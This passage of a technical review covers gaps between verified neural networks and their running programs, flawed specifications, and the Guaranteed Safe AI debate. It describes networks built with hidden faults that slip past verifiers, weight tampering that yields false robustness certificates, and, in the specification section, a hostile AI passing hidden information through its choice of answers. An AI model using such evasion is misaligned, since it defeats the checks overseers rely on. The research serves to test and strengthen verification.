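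A theorem that holds in exact arithmetic can fail for the program because of rounding. The function SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases as $x$ increases. Manino and colleagues found that in single precision it gives 0.9375 at 15 but 0.93749994 at about 15.000003. An error this small matters only when a decision is very close. They also translated VNN-COMP networks into C programs. For 2 of the 208 properties that verifiers had refuted, none of the known counterexamples worked on the C program, so a mismatch can also make a program look worse than it is. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues call this difference between the verified model and the running program the implementation gap in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025).

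### Early counterexamples

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that the gap can invalidate proofs about normally trained networks. They trained two small image classifiers, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and verified them with MIPVerify, a tool designed to be complete. They took 32 images from each dataset and dimmed each one until MIPVerify could only just prove the classifier robust around it. They then searched the neighbourhood of each dimmed image for an image that the running classifier labelled differently.

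Jia and Rinard repeated the search with each of five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. They found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. These included 32 of the 64 cases that used Winograd, a fast but less accurate algorithm, and 50 of the 256 cases that used the other four.

The 82 cases don't give a failure rate for ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. An incomplete verifier, CROWN, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images and for none of the dimmed ones. Its looser bounds happened to leave room for rounding errors. But when Jia and Rinard chose the network's weights as well as its inputs, CROWN returned a false proof, and they found counterexamples with all five implementations.

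### Theoretical and practical soundness

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the network's exact output. It is practically sound if everything it proves is true of every output that the deployed program could produce. The program may have several possible outputs for one input, because the order of addition can change between runs. If $r(x)$ is the set of those outputs, a practically sound proof of local robustness has to establish

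$$\forall x \in \mathcal{C},\; \forall z \in r(x),\; z > 0$$

where a positive $z$ means that the classifier chooses the correct label.

Verifiers that allow for rounding usually do so with interval arithmetic. They round the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so that the exact answer always stays inside. The range also contains the program's answer if the program adds in the same order as the verifier. It need not contain the answer from another order, as this sum shows:

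$$1 + 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24}$$

When the sum is computed from left to right, single precision can store every intermediate result exactly, so the verifier's range contains only 2. A program that starts with $2^{24}$ and adds the ones separately loses each one to rounding and gets 0, which is outside that range. If the verifier had added in the program's order, its range would have been 0 to 4, which contains both 0 and 2.

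A verifier that doesn't know the order in which the program adds numbers could get a safe lower bound by using the order that gives the lowest result. Szász and colleagues proved that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find that order, and they suspect that no fast method does. Tools based on straight-line bounds have the same weakness, because for a plain sum those bounds reduce to interval arithmetic.

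### Networks designed to mislead verifiers

To test real tools, Szász and colleagues then built five versions of a digit classifier with a hidden fault that depends on the computing environment. Each version normally labels 98.11% of test images correctly, but only 0.11% when the environment triggers the fault. The trigger is precision in two versions and the order in which numbers are added in the other three.

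The eight verifiers tested were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. β-CROWN was tested in three configurations, making ten in all. Each configuration tried to prove robustness around 100 images. Since some environment could reverse the labels, a practically sound verifier should not have proved robustness for any of the images.

| Trigger | Fault appeared in a tested environment | Configurations that missed the fault |
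|---|---|---|
| A different precision | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder to detect | Yes | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest to detect | No | 10 of 10 |

In every case in the first row, the fault appeared at a precision other than the verifier's, so the result shows only the danger of verifying at one precision and deploying at another. In the last row, none of the eight environments triggered the fault. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should detect it anyway, because few users can list every order of addition their system might use. An auditor who knows that the program always adds in one fixed order has less reason to worry.

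The third row is the strongest evidence, because the fault appeared in a real environment and six configurations failed to detect it. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono did detect it. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since those four tools may use wider ranges or happen to add numbers in a different order.

Small changes in the environment could trigger a fault. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, the network in the second row correctly labelled 0.11% of images when it received them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

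All these results assume an adversary who chose the network's weights and knew a good deal about the deployment environment. They matter to a company that downloads a model or buys one from a supplier it doesn't trust, but they don't show how often rounding invalidates proofs about honestly trained networks. An ordinary accuracy test would also have caught these particular faults, because an accuracy of 0.11% is obviously wrong. But the testers would have to use the deployed hardware, library and batch size, and they might miss a fault designed to change only a few labels.

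### A certifier that computed a bound of zero

Rounding can also corrupt the calculation that is supposed to prove robustness. Some certifiers rely on a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the gap between two labels' scores can change as the input changes. If the winning label leads another by a margin $m(x)$, no input within distance $\varepsilon$ can reverse their order as long as

$$m(x) > L\varepsilon$$

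The certifier computes $L$ once for each pair of labels, then checks each image in milliseconds. But if it wrongly computes $L = 0$, it passes every image with a positive margin, whatever the distance.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports this error in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. The paper's example network has two weights, about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$ and its negative. It gives one label to positive inputs and another to negative ones, so a tiny change near zero can flip its answer. The earlier certifier computed a Lipschitz bound of zero, probably because the square of such a small weight rounds to zero. It therefore certified every output as robust at every distance.

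Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets its specification. This work exposed the rounding flaw and two ordinary bugs in the earlier certifier. The replacement calculates with exact fractions. For the same two-weight network, it gave a bound of about $7 \times 10^{-12}$, which is far too high but safe, and it did not certify the output at the decision boundary. Exact arithmetic is slow, and computing the bounds for a CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours.

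Tobler and colleagues acknowledged that the verified certifier still treated the network as if it ran in exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the consequences on classifiers of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. All three had false certificates, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances people certify in practice, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search through ordinary images found none.

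Murray then altered the weights as an adversary might. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. For the other two classifiers, it refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates, and it may have missed more. The certifier could not have detected the alteration, because the changes cancel out almost completely in exact arithmetic.

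### Proofs that allow for rounding

The most direct remedy is to prove the property for the rounded calculation. Murray does this for Lipschitz certificates by tightening the check to

$$\hat{m}(x) - L\varepsilon - (E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}}) > 0$$

Here $\hat{m}(x)$ is the margin that the program computes for image $x$. Rounding may have made it larger than the exact margin by at most $E_{\text{centre}}$. The exact margin can fall by at most $L\varepsilon$ between $x$ and a nearby image, and rounding can reduce the program's margin there by at most $E_{\text{ball}}$. If $\hat{m}(x)$ is still positive after subtracting all three bounds, the program gives every image in the neighbourhood the same label as $x$.

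Both error terms come from a standard result about sums. When a program adds $n$ products, the rounding error is at most a fraction

$$(1+u)^n - 1$$

of the products' total size (ignoring their signs), plus a minute allowance for numbers near zero. This holds for any order of addition, which avoids the difficulty in the sum with two ones. In single precision $u$ is $2^{-24}$, so for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image the limit is about 0.02%. In half precision, with 11 binary digits, $u$ is $2^{-11}$ and the limit is about 350%. Murray's method certified nothing in half precision.

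The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray could certify. The last column shows the share after tightening the error terms with measurements from running the same network in double precision before deployment.

| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Single precision | Single precision, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
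| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics data | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

Allowing for rounding worsens results only slightly on most tasks. The effect is larger on CIFAR-10, although its network has the same architecture as the one for 62 classes of characters. Murray attributes this to the large input size of the photographs combined with a small certified distance. Computing the spectral norms, the slowest part of finding the Lipschitz bounds, took 19.5 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with many hours using exact fractions.

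Murray compared the method with ERAN, the only other public tool known to handle rounding soundly in networks of this size. On the 47-class task, the share of inputs that ERAN both certified and labelled correctly fell from 54.54% to 0.69% once it allowed for single-precision rounding, even though Murray's set-up counted only part of that rounding. A proof assistant has checked the theory behind Murray's method, but nobody has verified the Python program that applies it. The program covers only simple ReLU networks, and the theory doesn't cover hardware-specific shortcuts that combine several operations.

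### Verifying the code

Another option is to verify the program's code, but the software verifiers that Manino and colleagues tested rarely reached a definite answer, and newer versions don't always do better. The 2024 version of one tool, ESBMC, answered 162 of the 912 benchmark cases correctly and none incorrectly. The 2025 version answered 231 correctly but ten incorrectly, and the 2026 version answered 114 correctly and none incorrectly.

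Even a proof about C code does not cover the compiler, which turns the code into processor instructions. *Vosti* (2026), a paper on repeatable outputs from language models, describes Volta, a tool that compares low-level code for graphics processors with a reference version. Volta treats arithmetic as exact, so it can detect a wrong formula but not a difference in rounding.

### Integer and fixed-point networks

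A developer can avoid most of the problem by using whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. Adding these numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as no total exceeds the largest number the format can hold. This need not make verification much harder. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that, for the usual kind of specification, verifying networks with limited-precision numbers is in the same broad class of difficulty as verifying them in exact arithmetic, though specifications about individual bits can be harder.

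Converting a trained network to whole numbers changes its weights, so the developer needs a new proof and a new accuracy test. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied robust training for such networks far less than for ordinary ones.

### A fixed execution order

The developer can instead make the program add in the same order every time. This is easy for case B's small network, which can run on a single processor core. On graphics processors, a fixed order can make the program much slower. The available measurements come from language models, which are too large to verify, but they show how large the slowdown can be. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output cut a server's throughput by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower method.

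That slowdown is shrinking. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made a model's output independent of the other requests in its batch while taking 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings. Existing repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using custom software for this purpose and describes the slowdown as minimal. However, a fixed order only makes the program repeatable. For the proof to apply, the verifier must follow the same order, with the same precision and rounding rules, or use a bound that holds for every order.

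### Certifying with a margin

The simplest remedy is to prove slightly more than the claim requires. For example, a developer might prove robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claim it only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because the verifier's error could exceed the margin and an adversary can increase that error.

A margin works if somebody has proved a limit on the rounding error. In case B, the manufacturer could prove that the exact recommendation stays between −1,990 and +1,990 feet per minute. If an error analysis shows that rounding moves the output by less than 10 feet per minute, the installed program stays within the claimed limit of 2,000. Without that analysis, the margin is a guess, which Murray's experiments suggest would be fairly good for a network that the manufacturer trained itself in single precision and poor for a network from an unknown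 source.

### What has to match

Case B's manufacturer estimated a 5% chance that the installed program differs from the verified network. An auditor can test that estimate by comparing the two item by item. Aviation rules also treat moving a trained model to its target hardware as a step that needs its own evidence.

Rounding is only one source of differences. *Scalpel* (2025), a study of software for running neural networks in cars, found that converting a model from another format could leave parameters mismatched, causing invalid numbers and inconsistent outputs. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 silent errors in software that runs language models and attributed about 19% of them purely to numerical precision. Most of the rest came from coding mistakes, which can change outputs far more than rounding does.

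The auditor should also run both versions on the same inputs, including some where the top two labels have nearly equal scores. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) explains that a numerical difference is harmless when the leading label is well ahead and becomes visible only when it changes which label leads. A comparison that uses only inputs with a clear leading label could therefore miss the difference.

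The libraries need checking even when the network file is identical. Murray avoided running the test networks in TensorFlow, a common library, because its single-precision mode replaces the smallest numbers with zero, which the main proof doesn't allow. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the same language model produces different scores for the same question on different combinations of hardware and software.

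| Must be identical | What can go wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Conversion to another format rounds, reorders or loses parameters | Extract the weights from the installed program and compare every number with those in the proof |
| Precision | The proof assumes double precision and the program uses single or half | The number format of the weights, the inputs and the intermediate sums, and the rounding rule |
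| Libraries | A new version changes the order of addition, merges operations or contains a bug | Version numbers, compiler settings and the method used for each type of layer |
| Hardware | A different processor or batch size splits the sums differently | The processor model, number of parallel threads and batch size, unless the proof covers every order |
| Pre-processing | The program scales, crops or reorders inputs differently, or uses other units | Pass the same raw sensor readings or images through both versions and compare what reaches the network |

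## Checking the specification and assumptions behind a proof

Suppose an auditor finds that case B's installed program matches the verified network in weights, precision, libraries, hardware and pre-processing. The theorem then applies to the software in the aircraft, but the specification might still permit dangerous advice, or the proof might depend on an assumption about the sensors that is false in flight. A verifier takes the specification and the assumptions as given, so people have to check them separately.

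### What certified accuracy means

Research on robust classifiers often reports results such as "certified accuracy of 60% at a radius of 2/255". This means the classifier labels 60% of the test images correctly, with a proof that changing each pixel by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels can't alter those labels. An attacker limited to such changes can't reduce accuracy on the test images below 60%. The other 40% are images that the classifier mislabels, that a small change can cause it to mislabel, or that the verifier could not decide. If clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) is 75%, the classifier mislabels 25% of the images, and the remaining 15% are fragile or undecided.

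The table lists what this figure would leave out if it came from 1,000 photographs taken by the robot arm's camera.

| Left out | Example |
|---|---|
| New photographs | Each proof is exact, but 60% is the share of a sample. For new photographs from the same source, the 95% interval is about 57% to 63% |
| Larger changes | A shadow, or a camera turned by one degree, alters many pixels by far more than two levels |
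| Labelling mistakes | If a person wrongly marked a photograph "clear" and the classifier repeats the mistake, the photograph counts towards the 60% |
| The cost of each error | Missing a worker counts the same as stopping the arm for an empty floor |
| The rest of the system | The brakes may be slow, or the arm may ignore the label |

Even a useless classifier that answers "clear" to every image would have a certified accuracy of 60% if 600 of the 1,000 photographs showed an empty floor. An auditor should therefore ask for certified accuracy on only the photographs that show workers, which would be zero for this classifier.

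The factory could also run the verifier on each new photograph during operation. That would show whether the system's label is stable, but not whether it is correct, since no person has labelled the photograph.

### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists were arguing about the value of such theorems long before neural networks became common. In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that formal verification would never play the role in software that proofs play in mathematics. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, looked for mistakes, simplified it and used the result, and that nobody would do this for a proof about a program because such proofs are long and dull. De Millo and colleagues also objected that real programs have complicated specifications and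 keep changing, and that a tiny change to a program can completely alter what it does, whereas a slightly thinner beam is only slightly weaker.

The article delighted some readers. Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that it had explained why he need not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in another *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later wrote that the article made some excellent observations, but that it compared a reasonable engineering approach that ignored verification with an unrealistic view of verification held only by verification's most naive supporters.

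The objection that nobody reads program proofs is much weaker now that a small program can check a proof certificate of any length. But the checker can't determine whether the theorem is the one people wanted. An earlier version of the article by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis opened with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser to someone who proposes a precise definition to replace a vague intuition: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" No proof can answer this, because one of the two things being compared is an intuition. People have to read the specification, which is often much shorter than the program, and argue about it, much as mathematicians argue about a proof.

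In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that people can prove theorems about a program as an abstract object, but can only establish by observation how it behaves on a physical machine. Supporters of verification replied that they had always understood their proofs as conditional, showing what a program does if the machine behaves as modelled. The two positions are close, because a conditional proof still needs evidence that its condition holds, and Fetzer was right that this evidence can't be another proof of the same kind.

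### Bugs in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for places where such conditions fail in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. Each system has 20,000 to 54,000 lines of code and a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code and specifications, tested the systems with faulty networks and file systems, and found 16 bugs.

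| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could lead IronFleet's tools to accept incorrect programs |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| The verified protocols | 0 | – |

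Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the environment the systems ran in. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data, so a user might see the reply to a request but not the request itself. In Verdi, a user could hide a second command inside the text of a request, which made later requests return the wrong values.

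The protocols are the rules by which the computers agree on the data, and they are hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study, searched specifically for protocol bugs and found none. They also reviewed known bugs in unverified systems and found many protocol bugs, even in mature systems. This is good evidence that the proofs prevented protocol bugs, but it comes from only three prototypes, and nobody can tell how many bugs the search missed.

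The faulty parts usually had only a few hundred lines of code, so an auditor can examine them closely. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts alone, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs. In case B, the corresponding part is the code that reads the sensors, converts the units and passes six numbers to the network. An hour spent testing that code will probably reveal more than an hour spent on the verified network.

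The gap in IronFleet's specification had caused no harm because the program carried out each request only once, even though the specification did not require it to. But according to *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026), Fonseca's team removed this protection with a small patch, and the altered program still passed verification. A later project, IronSpec, found ten bugs in the specifications of six verified systems. Each bug allowed an incorrect program to pass.

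### Guaranteed Safe AI

A proof about a protocol or a network's output covers only a small part of what makes a system safe. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI in 2024 to extend proof to an AI system's effects in the world. It has three components: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. In one common design, a powerful AI system must submit a proof of safety with each proposed action, and a simple "gatekeeper" program allows the action only if the proof is valid.

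Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Component | Lower levels | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 0: none<br>1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited<br>4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics<br>5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
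| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges<br>3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 5: rules that AI writes and people audit<br>7: everything that humans might want in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests<br>2: a standard set of tests | 7: a search that would cover every input given unlimited time<br>9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero<br>10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

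A safety benchmark is a level 2 verifier on this scale. Case B's proof reaches level 9 for its verifier but only level 3 for its specification. It has no world model because the property it proves concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. Reporting only the verifier's level would therefore be misleading.

Dalrymple and colleagues think that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the plan for a British government research programme that Dalrymple leads, accepts levels 7 to 9. At level 7, the risk estimate is guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computing time, so a computation that stops earlier may miss an important way the system could fail.

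The framework allows for errors in the world model. Suppose the chance that the model goes wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, given that it has been right so far. If a proof shows that the system is safe for $n$ steps in the model, then the probability that it is safe for $n$ steps in reality is at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but 37% for 10,000. Developers have to estimate $\varepsilon$ from observation. By the rule of three, they need about 30,000 independent steps without a discrepancy to support a value of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Testing therefore limits this type of guarantee, though the tests check the model's predictions instead of the AI system's safety record.

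### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson gave the most detailed criticism of these plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has ever produced a proof about the physical behaviour of a deployed machine. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the result covered only the software's internal design. By one analysis that Dickson cites, programming failures account for about 20% of the risk of a failed Mars mission, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

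Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people requires simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a guarantee needs a model that is never wrong but need not be exact. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees is enough if the danger begins at 60. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and probably for much that can't. To show that a virus is harmless, Ammann suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus can't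 infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This reply addresses the claim that only a full simulation would be enough. But the proposed test covers only one route to harm, and Dickson had already mentioned another, inserting the DNA directly into human cells. A model is a sound overapproximation only if it includes every route that matters, and biologists would have to do research to establish that. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, commented under Ammann's post that it was "risible" to claim that people can build overapproximations that are both sound and informative. He gave no argument for this there, and engineers already build such overapproximations for aircraft controllers, but Ammann has no working example for viruses or human behaviour.

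### Obtaining initial data

A model also needs data on the current state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that perfect knowledge of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Dickson objects that this problem deserves more than a footnote, since collecting such data is often the most expensive part of modelling. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

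Ammann answers that complete data are necessary only for exact predictions. If the model gives a range for an unknown quantity, the proof covers every value in that range. In Case B, nobody has to know the six sensor readings in advance, because the theorem holds for every combination within the stated limits. The manufacturer still has to show that real readings stay within those limits, and its engineers put the doubt about this at 10%, more than for any other part of their argument. Using ranges greatly reduces the data that a proof needs, but the evidence for the ranges may still be the weakest part of the argument.

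As a second line of defence, Ammann proposes a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a simpler, safer controller when they disagree. In one version of this design, the proof only has to show that the advanced controller will stay, over the next few steps, in a region from which the simple controller can recover, so the advanced controller itself does not have to be proved safe.

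A guarantee that depends on an assumption is more useful when something checks the assumption during operation. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such monitoring is an excellent idea but goes too far in saying it would be pointless if anyone believed in the guarantee. The design does require a safe fallback. Case B's network can switch itself off and leave the decision to the pilots, but nobody can recall a virus that a machine has made and someone has released.

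### Specifying harm

Everyone in this debate agrees that harm is hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler criterion for harm may match human judgement in ordinary situations but fail once a capable AI system optimises for it. Dickson adds that a genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context, so even a perfect test of authenticity would not identify misinformation.

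Ammann accepts the point about chatbots and doesn't recommend the framework for them. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well, where engineers can specify which states of the system are unacceptable. Hatfield-Dodds finds this frustrating because, he says, supporters describe narrow, well-understood systems when they argue that the framework is feasible, and general AI systems when they argue that it is necessary. He acknowledges that different supporters often make the two arguments, but a reader should check that both arguments concern the same system. Case A's assistant is outside the areas for which Ammann recommends the framework.

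The dispute over DNA synthesis machines is partly about which specification to prove. The critics' examples are based on the last row of this table, while the supporters' replies are mostly about the first two rows.

| Specification | What somebody has to know | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The machine makes only sequences on an approved list | Which sequences are safe | Whether the list is right. The machine also can't make useful new sequences |
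| The machine never makes certain listed pathogens | The genomes of those pathogens | Whether it could make a dangerous pathogen that is not on the list |
| The risk from any sequence stays below a limit | Every way in which a sequence could harm people | Whether the biological model is right, and nobody has such a model yet |

Hatfield-Dodds had criticised Steve Omohundro's proposal in the talk. Omohundro wrote in a comment under Ammann's post that he had meant an approved list, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board. A proof that the machine enforces such a list is realistic because it concerns only the machine. It would be valuable against an AI system that tries to order something forbidden, but the board would have to answer the hard biological question.

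A specification can also permit more than its designers realise. If many answers satisfy it, a hostile AI system could use its choice among them to pass on hidden information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that only one answer satisfies the specification. The system can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical tasks have exactly one acceptable answer, so she also suggests a weaker requirement that limits the system's choice.

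### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds's central objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* is that the framework has not solved the problem but "just moved it around", since somebody must now show that the world model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that theirs puts those beliefs in writing. Both are right, but moving the problem helps only if the written assumptions are easier to check than the original claim. An auditor can check six sensor ranges more easily than $10^{18}$ combinations of readings. But the assumption that the model includes every way in which the system could harm people is as hard to check as the original claim.

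Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated plans reliably, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't show that the models they need for safety are possible, because an attacker's model only has to be accurate about one plan that works, while a safety model has to cover every plan that might work. People may also be unable to inspect a model inside an AI system.

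Supporters have a better answer to another of Hatfield-Dodds's objections, that the weights of large models are too complicated to reason about. Ammann and Omohundro agree with him and propose verifying the actions that reach the gatekeeper instead of the network that generates them. Dickson accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero, and Ammann replies that proving a failure rate of at most 1% would also count as a guarantee. In early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds called the whole programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair, because the paper was less than a year old and several projects had only just received funding.

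### Undecidability

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out proofs of AI safety altogether, usually citing Rice's theorem. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, and it means that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it ever sends a launch command. Suppose one could. For any program $P$ that does not itself send the command, we could write a new program that runs $P$ and then sends it. The new program sends the command exactly when $P$ finishes, so the procedure could determine whether any such $P$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

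The theorem doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. Engineers can design a program so that its safety is easy to prove, for instance by adding the line of code that keeps case B's recommendations within the limits. They can also use a verifier that sometimes answers "unknown", since the theorem excludes only a procedure that always gives the right answer.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to case B's network, because the network has no loops that could run forever and only finitely many possible inputs. Trying every input would always give the right answer, but it would take too long. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* makes a similar argument, reporting a proof that even simplified forms of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. Such results describe the hardest cases. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete,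 yet verifiers settled most of the properties in the 2026 competition.

Because of undecidability, a gatekeeper that examines programs written by an AI system must reject some safe programs if it is to always finish and never approve an unsafe one. A developer can accept this limitation by requiring the AI system to supply a proof with each program and rejecting any program that comes without one.

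### AI-written proofs

Until recently, few developers could afford such proofs. AI systems now write them much more cheaply, which has weakened some of De Millo and colleagues' practical objections. They thought constant changes to programs would make verification unmanageable. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, still lists the upkeep of proofs among the method's biggest costs, because a small change in a data type can break many proofs, but it found language models effective at repairing them. When a model reported that something was impossible to prove, it also produced counterexamples that helped the programmers find their mistake.

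*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 formal specifications to test whether language models, given a specification, can write a program and prove that it meets the specification. CLEVER, a benchmark for the proof checker Lean, also makes models write the specification from an English description. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed one of CLEVER's 161 problems within ten minutes.

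*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with newer AI agents, which completed up to 59 problems. That score understates the agents' ability. They reported that many of the remaining problems were impossible because the official specifications, written by people, were wrong. Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of the 161 official specifications contained errors, and CLEVER's designers accepted all of these findings. The agents solved 75% to 96% of the problems whose specification and other fixed parts were sound. For these short programs, writing the proof is now easier than getting the specification right.

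CLEVER accepts a model's specification if the model proves it equivalent to the official one. This test can accept a useless specification if the official one is also useless, because two specifications that no program could satisfy are equivalent. It can also reject a good specification. For 13 problems, the English description had more than one reasonable reading, and the model chose a different one from the designers.

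### Proved programs with empty or weak specifications

When an AI system writes the program, the proof and the specification, "verified" may mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. On HumanEval, a set of simple programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition (a statement of what must be true of the output) that referred to a separately written specification.

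The 1.9% is easy to misread because it would exclude a program with a good postcondition of its own. More revealingly, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. Dafny had checked that they were well formed and would finish, but had proved nothing about their answers. This happened because the earlier method gave the model an example without a postcondition. Even a postcondition that refers to a specification does not guarantee that a program is correct. In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, every verified program had such a postcondition, but 11% to 15% of the programs still failed hidden tests.

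A postcondition can also be too weak. Silva and colleagues describe a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its postcondition required only that the result not be negative. They replaced the program with one that always returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original program returns 462.

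Silva and colleagues turn this into a general test. Let $A(x)$ be the set of outputs that the specification allows for input $x$. They call the specification strong if $A(x)$ contains exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it contains more than one for some input. They prove that a specification is weak by producing a second program that also passes verification and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. They prove that it is strong by showing that any two outputs allowed for the same input are equal.

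They applied the test to 3,910 programs from two collections. In one collection, a language model had written the specifications and labelled them strong or weak. In that collection's single-program files, 70% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. People had labelled the specifications in the other collection, and 20 of their 218 labels were wrong. In 19 of those cases, they had labelled a weak specification strong.

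A specification that is weak in this sense can still be right. Case B's specification allows any vertical speed within the limits, and a safety limit is supposed to leave that freedom. A strong specification can also be wrong, if the only answer it allows is not what people wanted. The test is most useful when someone claims that a specification describes everything a program should do.

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether specifications match people's intentions. They asked AI agents to write specifications for 581 programming contest problems, then ran the specifications on known right and wrong examples, including inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 78% of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51% to 58%, although they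 could often write correct programs for problems whose specifications they got wrong. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that these tests caught.

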